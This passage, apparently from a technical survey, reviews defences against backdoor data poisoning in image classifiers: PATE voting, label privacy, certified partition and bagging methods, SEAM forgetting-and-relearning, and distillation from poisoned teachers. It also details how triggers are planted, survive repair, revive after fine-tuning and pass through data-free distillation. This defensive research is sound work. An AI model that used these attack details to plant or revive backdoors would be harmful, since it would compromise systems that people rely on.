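Razmi and colleagues set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the public pool and divided the other 40,000 among 200 teachers. The pool came from the same poisoned dataset, so in the heavy attack it would have contained about 500 of the 2,500 patched images. This is a harder test for PATE than using a separate, trustworthy pool, with which the student might never see the trigger during training.

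Each teacher received 200 images, or about 20 per class. In the truck example, about 10 of a teacher's 20 truck images would carry the patch and the label "deer". The attack reached almost every teacher, so the vote-margin guarantee offered no protection.

The researchers then varied one setting at a time:

| Change | Clean accuracy | ASR | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More teachers | Lower | Lower | Each teacher learns from fewer images |
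| Fewer queries (images sent to the teachers) | Lower | Lower | The student sees fewer images, including fewer patched ones |
| Higher threshold | Little change, or higher | Lower | Disputed images drop out |
| More noise on the final counts | Much lower | Lower | More labels are random |

The threshold works because the teachers disagree about a patched truck. Those that have learned the patch vote "deer" and the rest mostly vote "truck", so both classes may fall short of the threshold. Razmi and colleagues chose 180 out of 200 for CIFAR-10, which is stricter than Papernot and colleagues recommend. Raising the threshold lowered the ASR without much harm to accuracy, so a defender who cannot measure the ASR risks less by raising the threshold than by adding noise.

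Noise was a much less efficient defence. Even with σ₂ at 175, ε was still about 4, because the teachers answered 10,000 queries and each answer costs some privacy. Papernot and colleagues give a worst-case formula for q answers that reproduces this figure:

ε = q · λ / σ₂² + ln(1/δ) / (λ − 1)

λ can be any number above 1, and the defender uses the one that gives the smallest ε. With q = 10,000 answers, σ₂ = 175 and δ = 0.00001, ε is 4.2. With 1,000 answers, ε would be 1.3. To reach ε = 1 with 10,000 answers, σ₂ would have to be about 690, more than three times the maximum of 200 votes that a class can receive.

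With σ₂ = 175 and ten classes, even a unanimous vote produces the right label only about 39% of the time, roughly the same as randomised response with ε = 1.7. This noise scrambles the labels of patched images, but it also removes much of the information the student needs to recognise ordinary ones.

The noise therefore provides the privacy, while voting and discarding provide most of the protection against the backdoor. The vote counts help to explain why PATE without noise stopped the attack with 500 planted images. About 400 of those images would go to the teachers, an average of two each, and about 27 teachers would receive none by chance. Even if all the others learned the trigger, "deer" would have about 173 votes, just short of the threshold of 180. This explanation doesn't hold for 2,500 planted images, where the defence probably worked because many teachers failed to learn the patch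 from ten examples.

PATE looks worse when the defender also wants privacy. Razmi and colleagues found that DP-SGD could be more accurate, while *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites earlier work in which PATE beat DP-SGD at the same privacy budget. The number of queries may explain some of the disagreement. Razmi and colleagues used 10,000 for most comparisons because a smaller number would have removed many patched images and given PATE an unfair advantage. A defender could take that advantage by making fewer queries, which would also use less of the privacy budget. However, results with fewer queries varied between runs, depending on which patched images were sampled.

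### When splitting the data is not enough

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) shows that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records as well as their share of the dataset. The paper uses the term "poisoning overfitting" for cases where the attack success rate (ASR) falls as the dataset shrinks, even though the poisoned share stays the same. A model that sees only a few patched images can memorise them without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. This matters for voting because dividing a dataset at random leaves the poisoned share in each part roughly unchanged. If only the share mattered, every teacher would learn the backdoor and voting would not help.

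Backdoor attacks depend on the absolute number of poisoned records, which is why about 250 documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes. Here that dependence helps the defender, because splitting the data among the teachers reduces the number of poisoned records that each one is trained on.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64×64 pixels. They put a black square in the centre of some images, changed the labels of those images to the target class, and compared one model with a vote of 16 models trained on separate parts of the data. They did not use a threshold or a student model.

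| Patch size | Poisoned images | Average per teacher | ASR, one model | ASR, 16 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 pixels | 32 | 2 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16×16 pixels | 128 | 8 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16×16 pixels | 1,281 | 80 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1×1 pixel | 1,281 | 80 | 67.4% | 0.35% |
| 1×1 pixel | 3,843 | 240 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 80 poisoned images per teacher, splitting almost completely eliminated the one-pixel backdoor but had no real effect on the large patch. PATE's success against a 4×4 patch on CIFAR-10 therefore may not extend to more conspicuous triggers. A threshold would not help once nearly all the teachers have learned the trigger, because they would agree on the attacker's label.

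Splitting also reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 18.3%, since each model had only about 80 images for each of the 1,000 classes. Voting recovered only part of the accuracy that the individual models lost. As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi suggest limiting the number of teachers to the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. A defender can estimate how many examples a model needs with little compute by training a few models on small samples.

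### Guarantees from partitions and bags

A defender can also skip the student and use the teachers' vote as the classifier. The vote margin then gives a guarantee for each prediction. This guarantee also applies to triggered images if the teachers would have classified them correctly without poisoned training data.

Levine and Feizi partition the training set. Bagging, a related method, trains each model on a small random sample, so one record can appear in several samples. If 350 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and each model trains on 50, about 70% of the models train on no poisoned images. These models can outvote the rest if they mostly agree. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, measured this guarantee on test images with a white 2×2 patch.

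| Method, CIFAR-10 | Changes covered | Certified number of changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 partitions, trained from scratch | Added or removed records | 9 (median) | 70.2% |
| 250 partitions, trained from scratch | Added or removed records | 5 (median) | 55.7% |
| 1,000 partitions of the labels, images trusted | Changed labels | 392 (median) | 89.0% |
| Bagging, trained from scratch | Added, removed or altered records | 20 (average) | 56.6% |
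| Bagging, pre-trained image network | Added, removed or altered records | 358 (average) | 90.7% |

The medians cover all test images, while the averages cover only those the classifier got right, so the two are not directly comparable. Good image features clearly improve both. Models trained from scratch on small parts of the data are inaccurate and disagree with each other, so the margins are narrow. This is why 250 partitions gave a weaker guarantee than 50, even though more voters allow a larger maximum margin.

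Levine and Feizi certified robustness to 392 changed labels, more than twice the 175 that Rosenfeld and colleagues certified by averaging over label noise. Each of Levine and Feizi's models learned from all the images but only its own share of the labels. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version of the method kept 95.5% certified accuracy with 5,952 of 13,007 labels changed. Like label DP, the guarantee treats the images as fixed, so it does not protect against a clean-label attack.

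Bagging with a pre-trained network does cover altered images, as long as the network is clean. Liu, Qu and colleagues used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet, and assumed it had not been poisoned. For each sample of the training data, they trained only a small classifier on CLIP's features. A vote among the nearest training images, using the same features, was certified against an average of 962 poisoned records, with 86.5% accuracy.

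*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines partitioning by using each part of the data in several models, in a fixed pattern that improves the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproved conjecture, that partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn as efficiently as possible from limited data. If the conjecture is right, better guarantees will have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples, which fits the large gains from pre-trained features.

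These guarantees require the defender to run every model for each prediction. Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrower networks in 2.9 hours, less than the 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. PATE avoids this slowdown by replacing the teachers with one student model, but the defender loses the guarantee for individual predictions because the vote margin protects only the labels the student learns from.

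### Voting on private labels

Malek and colleagues adapted PATE to label DP in the same paper that introduced ALIBI. Since the images are public in this setting, each teacher can learn from all of them and needs private labels only for its own part. The student can also use every image, and needs only a few labels from the teachers. With 200 teachers and 500 answered queries, the student reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.6, more than nine points above ALIBI at ε = 2.1. However, the defender must train 200 teachers on the full image collection, which takes a lot of computation.

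This design closely resembles the label partitions of Levine and Feizi, so the same vote-margin argument applies to the votes before noise is added. If an attacker plants 500 labels, each teacher receives only two or three among its 250, which helps the defender. It also helps that only about five of the student's 500 queries will show patched trucks, if the queries are a random sample of the 50,000 images.

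The unlabelled images could still create a problem, because the teachers train partly on their own confident predictions for them. A teacher that learned the trigger from two or three examples could label the other patched images "deer" and reinforce its own mistake, much as the second stage of LP-2ST can. Malek and colleagues tested whether their models memorised individual wrong labels, not whether they learned a trigger, and Razmi and colleagues tested only the standard form of PATE. The label-private form is a promising candidate for a backdoor test.

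### Private distillation without a vote

Some newer methods keep the privacy noise but use only one teacher. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained teacher model and no access to its training data. A generator creates images, the teacher labels them, and the method adds noise before the student learns from the result. In its label-privacy mode, the method applies randomised response to the teacher's label using the student's k most probable classes, as RRTop-k does with the k most probable classes under a prior.

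The student reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 in the mode that protects whole records. In the mode that protects only labels, it reached 97.6% on handwritten digits at ε = 1, compared with 95.8% for LP-2ST. The comparisons with 26 earlier methods measure accuracy at a given privacy budget, so they provide no evidence about backdoors.

There is little reason to expect the protection that PATE provides when the only teacher is poisoned, because no other teachers can outvote it or reveal a suspicious image by disagreeing with it. The privacy budget does not replace that protection. In label-privacy mode, ε limits the effect of changing one of the teacher's labels, but a backdoor can change its labels on every image that contains the trigger. The student's best protection may be that the generator never produces the trigger, so a test with a poisoned teacher would have to check whether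 the generator produces it.

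## Training on random or noisy labels before clean ones

PATE and label DP protect a model during training, but a downloaded model may already carry a backdoor. A defender can help remove the backdoor by training the model on random labels, which makes it forget what it has learned, and then retraining it on the ordinary task with correct labels and without the trigger.

Putting bad labels first could help in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

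- **Erasing:** random labels remove a backdoor that a model already has.
- **Preventing:** noisy labels stop a model from learning a backdoor from poisoned data.
- **Resisting:** a model pre-trained on noisy labels is harder to poison later.

Most of the research concerns erasing.

### Forgetting everything, then relearning the task

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced the main method, SEAM, in *Selective Amnesia*. The defender has a suspect model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, but does not know the trigger or even whether there is a backdoor. SEAM works as follows:

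1. Give each image in a small forgetting set a random wrong label, and train the model on the set for one pass.
2. Draw new wrong labels and repeat until the model's accuracy on these images is close to guessing. With ten classes the cut-off is 20%, and with two it is 60%.
3. Train the model on a separate recovery set with correct labels until it regains 97% of its original accuracy.

The method exploits catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to abruptly lose the ability to do an old task when they learn a new one. Training a suspect model on correct labels alone has much less effect because the model already classifies nearly all the clean images correctly, so its errors are small and the weights barely change.

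Zhu and colleagues compared a model's layers before and after using random labels to make it forget. The layers near the output had changed most, while the early layers still produced similar features, so recovery has to repair only part of the network. With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images for recovery, SEAM produced a model with 91.4% accuracy, whereas a new model trained on the same number of images reached 71.8%.

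### Why the backdoor should stay forgotten

Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a trained network as a linear model with fixed features. Each image x has a feature vector φ(x), and changing the weights by Δw changes the output by φ(x)·Δw. If the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of the forgetting images, then retraining on those images changes the weights by

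Δw = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r

Here λ is a constant that stabilises the calculation, I is the identity matrix, and r is the residual, the difference between the new labels and the model's current outputs.

Only the residual r depends on the labels. Suppose the model is 99% sure that an image shows a truck. The label "truck" leaves a residual of 0.01 for that class, while any wrong label leaves a residual of 0.99, which changes the weights about 99 times as much. Since the weight update Δw affects every input, it also changes the output for patched trucks, even though the defender has never seen the patch.

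A small experiment supports this part of the theory. Zhu and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy and 99% ASR for one pass on 1,000 clean images. They did this in ten separate runs, raising the number of wrong labels from 100 to 1,000. Accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, and ASR fell slightly faster.

The theory of the recovery stage compares the main feature directions of the recovery images, V_C, with those of any other set of images, V_X. The larger the overlap ‖V_XᵀV_C‖², the more recovery changes the random outputs that forgetting left for that other set. Ordinary test images overlap strongly with the recovery images, so the model regains the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues argue that triggered images overlap less, so recovery does not bring back the backdoor.

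Zhu and colleagues prove for several classes that random wrong labels maximise an upper and a lower limit on how much of an unknown backdoor is forgotten, which is weaker than their claim that such labels are the best possible choice. The proof of the lower limit also assumes that the matrix comparing the triggered images with the forgetting images is symmetric and invertible, which is not true in general. If a patch activates features that clean images never use, the weight change Δw is zero on those features and the backdoor can survive. The model should easily forget a trigger that shares many features with clean images, but it may also relearn that trigger during recovery.

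### Results on poisoned models

Zhu and colleagues tested four network designs on each of the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They used two attacks. Reflection poisons the training data with images that look like reflections in glass, and TrojanNet merges a small trigger-detecting network into the finished model. The forgetting set was 0.1% the size of the training data, and the recovery set was 10%.

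| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2–99.7% | 97.0–98.3% | 100% | 0–0.9% |
| GTSRB | 94.3–99.8% | 93.0–97.6% | 99.7–100% | 0.6–0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6–97.0% | 90.0–96.0% | 99.95–100% | 1.2–3.7% |

No model lost more than 2.5 points of accuracy. On the two ten-class datasets, the final ASR was well below the 10% that random guessing would give, so the repaired models probably classified most triggered images correctly. SEAM also lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor by only about one point on CIFAR-10, which matters because a defender may have to treat every downloaded model as suspect.

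A larger test used thousands of models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US research agency IARPA. The clean data for each model was only about 0.1% of the size of its training set, or a few examples per class. Zhu and colleagues scored the results by fidelity:

fidelity = (accuracy after − ASR after) / accuracy before

The SEAM paper compares its method with Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate.

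| TrojAI round | Task | SEAM | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | SEAM's time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Images | 89.8% | 53.4% | 71.3% | 39 s |
| 4 | Images | 88.8% | 54.2% | 72.8% | 39 s |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 88.3% | 67.3% | 64.5% | 41 s |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 89.2% | 64.2% | 63.4% | 47 s |
| 7 | Names in text | 92.7% | 61.9% | 67.1% | 49 s |

The other two methods took between 34 and 87 minutes per model. Fidelity does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from lost accuracy and how much from a surviving backdoor. For a model that began with 90% accuracy, a fidelity of 89% could mean 82% accuracy with an ASR of 2%, or 88% accuracy with an ASR of 8%. These scores therefore do not establish the claim that 0.1% of clean data "completely" suppresses the backdoor.

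SEAM works better with more clean data. Against TrojanNet on CIFAR-10, its fidelity was 96% with clean data equal to 10% of the training set, 89% with 1% and 85% with 0.1%. Over the same range, fidelity fell from 81% to 19% for neural attention distillation, which repairs a model with the help of a fine-tuned copy. With the 10% recovery set, SEAM took about 12 minutes for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 model, while training one from scratch on the full dataset took about three hours.

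### Triggers that resemble the ordinary task

SEAM did worse against triggers that are hard to separate from ordinary features. The next table gives further CIFAR-10 results from Zhu and colleagues, using a recovery set 1% the size of the training data. Adaptive-Blend is an attack that makes the network's inner layers represent triggered and clean images similarly. A natural backdoor is a pattern that pushes images towards one class even though nobody planted it.

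| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 88–99.9% | 7–9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 98–99% | 22–23% |
| Natural, recovery on training images | 72–85% | 43–60% |
| Natural, recovery on test images | 72–85% | 29–34% |

The overlap argument fits this pattern, because relearning the ordinary task also brings back features that the trigger uses. Natural backdoors are the extreme case because they come from the training data itself. Retraining on the same images to recover accuracy teaches the model these backdoors again, and unseen test images work better for recovery.

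Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues found a similar weakness outside image recognition in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024). They adapted SEAM to a neural network that detects botnet traffic and had been poisoned by a clean-label attack. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SEAM did not stop the attack. With 5%, it reduced the ASR from about 65% to 30%, and even with 10% it did not remove the backdoor completely.

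The poor result is more likely due to the trigger than to having only two classes. Severi and colleagues note that attacks on security classifiers usually need triggers built from features that matter to the real task, so the recovery stage may restore them. With two classes, a random wrong label is always the opposite one, but this is also true of the TrojAI sentiment models, on which SEAM worked much better.

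Getting enough clean data is harder in security than in image recognition, because experts have to check that network traffic is harmless, whereas almost anyone can confirm that a picture shows a truck. SEAM also requires a model that the defender can fine-tune, which rules out the decision-tree methods many security products use.

### The same wrong labels can preserve a backdoor

In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same first step as SEAM but got the opposite result. They fine-tuned poisoned models on a small set of mislabelled clean images, and the models lost their ordinary abilities but kept the backdoor. This happened across many attacks, and it made little difference whether the wrong labels were random or always the next class in the list.

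The learning rate probably explains the disagreement. Xie and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001. When they raised it to about 0.001, the backdoor disappeared along with the ordinary task, as in SEAM. SEAM stops the forgetting stage once accuracy on clean images falls to a cut-off. If the learning rate is too low, accuracy could reach that cut-off while the backdoor is still intact. The recovery stage would then restore the ordinary task without removing the backdoor.

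Xie and colleagues turned the surviving backdoor into a detector. They compare the mislabelled model, which mostly recognises triggers, with a second copy fine-tuned on correct labels. For the class that the original model predicts, they calculate

score = (confidence of the correctly tuned copy) / (confidence of the mislabelled copy)

An image of a truck with the trigger patch that the original model classifies as "deer" gets a low score, because the copy trained on wrong labels still predicts "deer" and the other copy mostly does not. Against one attack that slightly warps the image, a version of this rule detected more than 97% of triggered inputs while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean ones.

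Results from the copy tuned on correct labels also suggest that forgetting does not require wrong labels. With a very high learning rate, accuracy fell to almost zero within the first two passes, and the backdoor weakened. Accuracy then recovered to only about 80% with 2,000 clean images. SEAM kept accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 with about 500 recovery images, so random labels may help mainly by causing forgetting with less damage to useful features. This comparison is rough because the networks and training recipes differed.

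Wrong labels may do little if the defender can train only the last layer. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested confusion training with a pre-trained image network and a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. This detection method trains a model on the poisoned data and mislabelled clean images together so that it learns only the backdoor. It found none of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate stayed at 92% for a patch trigger and 89% for a blended one. With most of the network frozen, the mislabelled images could not stop the model from fitting many ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues' own defence includes an unlearning and recovery stage, which helps identify which parts of the pre-trained network are safe to use.

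### Can the backdoor come back?

Zhu and colleagues say that SEAM disables a backdoor but does not remove every trace of it. They fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 models on 10,000 further images, some of them poisoned. When more than 4% of these images carried the trigger, the attack success rate returned to at least 89%.

400 poisoned images might be enough to plant a new backdoor, so this result is not clear evidence that a hidden one had survived. Xie and colleagues planted patch backdoors in new CIFAR-10 models with about 150 poisoned images. A fair test would also poison a model that never had a backdoor and compare how quickly the two models learn the trigger.

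*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows that models repaired by other methods can have a very low ASR but retain features that an attacker can use to reactivate the backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), researchers repaired a model that answers questions about images and then fine-tuned it on poisoned examples. After two pruning defences, 50 examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes the backdoor's directions from the weights. The comparison did not include SEAM.

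Triggered images in the recovery set also weaken the defence. When Zhu and colleagues put one triggered image among 5,000 recovery images, average fidelity fell from 98% to 95%. With 50 triggered images, it fell to 65%. An attacker who controls the model's design could also put the backdoor in a separate network, which retraining the main one might not affect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that such an unusual structure would be easy to spot.

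Nobody appears to have published an attack aimed specifically at SEAM by late 2026, but two related attacks exploit machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training records, for instance after a privacy request. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a planted backdoor that becomes stronger when the model's owner unlearns certain clean records. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) adds camouflage images that keep a clean-label backdoor dormant until the owner unlearns them. These results show that making a model forget can strengthen a backdoor, but they do not apply directly to SEAM, which disrupts the whole task instead of selected records.

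### Noisy labels while a backdoor is forming

To prevent a backdoor, the noise has to act while the model is learning from poisoned data. The most direct evidence comes from Razmi and colleagues' tests of label DP. Both stages of LP-2ST used randomised labels, so the tests do not show what happens when clean labels follow. No published experiment appears to test that order on a poisoned dataset. The source of the second set of labels would be crucial, because if the defender returned to the original labels, the model would train on the planted ones again and could learn the backdoor then.

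Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide evidence against the idea that noisy labels prevent backdoors. *BackdoorMBTI* is a test suite with 17 attacks on images, text and audio that can add wrong labels to imitate the mistakes in real datasets. This noise had little effect on the attacks, but it improved the performance of defences. Ordinary labelling mistakes may therefore be too rare to prevent a backdoor, whereas randomised response with ε = 1 adds far more noise.

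Label noise confined to the triggered images weakens an attack. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), the attacker gives some of the poisoned images random labels to make them harder to detect. The attack success rate falls as the share of randomly labelled poisoned images grows. A defender cannot reproduce this exactly without knowing which images are poisoned.

Training methods designed to tolerate noisy labels can also stop a backdoor without added label noise. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) reports a test on CIFAR-100 with 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the training set). A small local trigger had an attack success rate of almost 100% with ordinary training and 0% with the new method, which gradually reduces the model's ability to fit difficult examples. The researchers argue that networks learn widely shared patterns first and memorise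 rare ones later.

An older noise-tolerant method in the same test also had an attack success rate (ASR) of almost 100%, so noise tolerance alone is not enough to defend against a backdoor. The explanation also depends on the trigger being rare. When Razmi and colleagues planted 2,500 patched images, their undefended models learned the backdoor before the ordinary task, so a method that limits late memorisation might have little effect.

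### Label noise in pre-training

Many developers start from a model that someone else has pre-trained on a large dataset with imperfect labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*. They pre-trained image networks on ImageNet and on 15 million captioned photographs, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels or captions corrupted. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer for each later task.

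On 14 tasks where the training and test images came from the same source, 5% or 10% noise improved average performance, and more noise reduced it. On tasks where the two sources differed, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches, even 5% noise reduced performance, and each increase made it worse.

Chen and colleagues explain this by how the network spreads information across its features. They break the features of a set of images into independent directions, each with a singular value σ that measures its strength. If p_i is the share of the total that belongs to direction i, and p₁ is the largest share, they calculate:

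- spread = −Σ p_i log p_i
- weakness of the main direction = −log p₁

For three directions with strengths 8, 1 and 1, the two measures are 0.64 and 0.22. For strengths of 4, 3 and 3, they rise to 1.09 and 0.92. Noise in pre-training shifts a network from the first pattern towards the second. A little extra spread gives the final layer more features for distinguishing familiar classes. With more noise, the extra directions mostly record labelling mistakes, and the strongest direction, which transfers best to unfamiliar images, becomes weaker.

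The benefit of slight noise can also be obtained without the noise. Chen and colleagues added a small network after the frozen features and trained it to preserve their content, reduce duplication and strengthen the main direction. With it, the network pre-trained on clean labels did best on familiar data. The method also helped large models pre-trained on noisy web data. For one model trained on two billion image–caption pairs, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on familiar data and from 66.9% to 70.3% on unfamiliar data.

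These experiments measured accuracy and included no trigger, so they do not show whether a model pre-trained on noisy labels resists later poisoning. Extra feature directions might help the model learn a trigger patch, or the disorder might make the patch harder to use. The noise was also mild by the standards of label DP. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, error rates of 5% to 30% correspond to an ε of about 9.9 down to 7.8, while ε = 1 would leave only 0.3% of the labels unchanged.

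Nobody appears to have pre-trained a model on noisy labels, poisoned the data for a later task and measured the ASR. The closest evidence is the revival test by Zhu and colleagues, but their models had previously carried the same backdoor, so they may have relearned it more easily than a model that had never seen the trigger would learn it.

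## Image models taught by one poisoned teacher

A defender who distrusts a downloaded model can also use it only as a teacher. The defender has the model label a set of images, trains a new student model on those labels, and deletes the original. Whether the backdoor reaches the student depends largely on which images the teacher labels.

### Clean images leave the backdoor behind

In the clearest result, Jha and colleagues trained a student on clean images, using a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs as labels. The teacher had 93.91% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.9%. The student reached 94.39% accuracy, and its ASR was 0.20%. A ResNet-18 that they trained on correctly labelled images had an ASR of 0.3% for a faint wave-pattern trigger, so by this measure the poisoned teacher made no difference.

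The training objective explains why. The student tries to minimise the average gap between its own probabilities and the teacher's:

average over training images x of KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x))

The backdoor changes the teacher's output only for images with the trigger, and a clean training set contains no such images. A student can therefore match its teacher perfectly on every training image without having the backdoor. The training images give it no basis for classifying a truck with the trigger patch as "deer".

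This isn't quite a proof, because soft labels can carry information about things the student never sees. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student model learned to recognise 3s without seeing any pictures of them. It could do this because other digits share curves with a 3, so the teacher's probability for "3" varied informatively from image to image. Clean photographs probably contain very little that resembles an artificial trigger, so the teacher's labels for them would carry no comparable information about it. An attacker who designs the soft labels directly, as in the softFLIP attack, can still plant a backdoor through clean images.

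Results were less consistent with other triggers. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) poisoned CIFAR-10 teachers with ten triggers and distilled each teacher into a student using 10,000 clean images. The student's attack success rate was below 5% for seven triggers, but 9.1%, 11.1% and 17.8% for the other three. The highest rate was for an 8×8 patch.

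These higher figures may reflect ordinary mistakes rather than a backdoor that partly got through, because the students were only 69% to 79% accurate and a large patch hides part of the image. Ma, Mitra and Wu (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, measured how often a trigger "succeeds" against students that had a clean teacher and clean data. On CIFAR-10, these students classified 3% to 4% of patched deer as frogs. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, they classified 7% to 39% of patched Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats, depending on the network and the training settings. An ASR of 18% is therefore hard to interpret without a matching test on a student of a clean teacher.

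### Artificial images can let it through

Defenders often have no clean images from the original task, for instance because the training data was medical or financial. Data-free distillation uses substitutes, and Hong and colleagues tested three kinds:

- **ZSKT** trains an image generator to find inputs on which the teacher and student disagree.
- **CMI** also creates images that expose disagreement, but adds further objectives to make them look more realistic.
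- **Single-image distillation** cuts thousands of small patches from one large picture and mixes them together.

All three methods transferred backdoors to the student. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten triggers had an ASR above 90% in the student. The next table shows some of the worst cases, with clean images for comparison. The last column adds a defence called ABD (Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD). Each cell gives accuracy followed by ASR.

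| Images for distillation | Trigger | Student | Student with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | Grid in a corner | 71.9%, 96.9% | 68.3%, 0.7% |
| ZSKT | Watermark | 82.7%, 93.9% | 78.2%, 22.5% |
| CMI | Square in a corner | 88.3%, 95.9% | 83.2%, 6.0% |
| CMI | Watermark | 89.1%, 99.0% | 79.8%, 8.0% |
| Patches of one picture | Grid in a corner | 79.8%, 99.6% | 78.2%, 14.5% |
| Patches of one picture | Watermark | 82.3%, 100% | 62.3%, 21.8% |
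| 10,000 clean images | Grid in a corner | 74.6%, 4.3% | – |
| 10,000 clean images | Watermark | 77.5%, 11.1% | – |

With ZSKT and CMI, the search for disagreement can lead to the trigger. A new student ignores the trigger, so its output for a patched truck is the same as for a plain one, while the teacher's output switches to "deer". Hong and colleagues express this as

KL(teacher(x + trigger) ‖ student(x)) ≥ KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x)).

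Adding the trigger increases the disagreement, so a generator that searches for disagreement may produce an image with something like the trigger in it. If it does, the student trains on the teacher's response to that image and learns the backdoor. The inequality shows only that this can happen, since the search might settle on other images first. The private distillation method of Liu, Ge and colleagues also uses one teacher to label generated images, so it could have the same weakness.

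Transfer through patches cut from a single picture needs a different explanation, because the teacher does not influence which patches the student sees. Hong and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images activate some of the same neurons as the trigger. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's outputs for triggered images from its outputs for clean ones, then applied it to the patches. The classifier flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark, which transferred, as for a faint trigger that did not transfer. The same test on generated images showed no clear pattern.

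Some triggers rarely transferred under ZSKT, with an ASR of 0% for a wave pattern and 0.3% for one of the near-invisible triggers. Hong and colleagues think that triggers spread across the whole image are harder to pass on, but a blended trigger, which also covers the image, reached 74.4%. Jha and colleagues got their near-zero ASR in distillation experiments with a wave pattern, a type of trigger that may be unusually hard to transfer. The clean-image results for patches are less clear-cut, but still much better than the data-free ones.

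Whether a backdoor reaches the student also depends on the teacher and the task. With a deeper teacher, the grid trigger's ASR under ZSKT fell from 96.9% to 4.6%. On German traffic signs, every attack Hong and colleagues tried reached the student. Blocking one trigger from one teacher therefore does not show that a distillation method is safe.

ABD first makes copies of the teacher in which the feature channels of the last few layers are shuffled. Shuffling usually ruins the prediction for an ordinary image, which depends on many channels, but a trigger depends on only a few and often still produces the target label. ABD therefore treats an image as suspicious if the copies and the original teacher agree on it. It steers the generator away from such images or, when the images are fixed, gives them less weight. Near the end of training, ABD also searches for a single small change that alters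 the student's output on most images, and trains the student to ignore that change.

Neither part alone was enough for every trigger. The shuffled copies alone cut the grid trigger's attack success rate from 88% to 0.3%, but the watermark's only from 94% to 57%. Using both parts cut the watermark's rate to 22.5%. Accuracy fell by anywhere from less than 2 points to 20. A defender who can collect real, trigger-free images from the same task gets similar protection without ABD.

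### Poisoned images under a clean teacher

A trustworthy teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student either if an attacker can add images to the distillation set. Ma and colleagues started with an ordinary dirty-label attack and varied w, the weight on the teacher's soft labels. At w = 0, the student learned only from the dataset's labels, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%. The ASR fell towards zero as w approached 1, because the clean teacher still classified the patched deer as deer. CIFAR-100 gave a similar result.

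This confirms that a clean teacher can correct planted labels, but only for images that it classifies correctly. An attacker can alter images so that a classifier mislabels them. Ma and colleagues added triggered images that the clean teacher already assigned to the target class, so its labels agreed with the planted ones. When both kinds of label had equal weight, the student's ASR ranged from 13% to almost 100%, depending on the type of alteration. Most students were about as accurate on clean images as one trained on clean data.

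The strongest versions of the attack worked even when the student learned from the teacher's labels alone. Poisoning 10% of one class, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 75%. The ASR stayed at 99% or more as the student shrank from 11 million parameters to 3 million.

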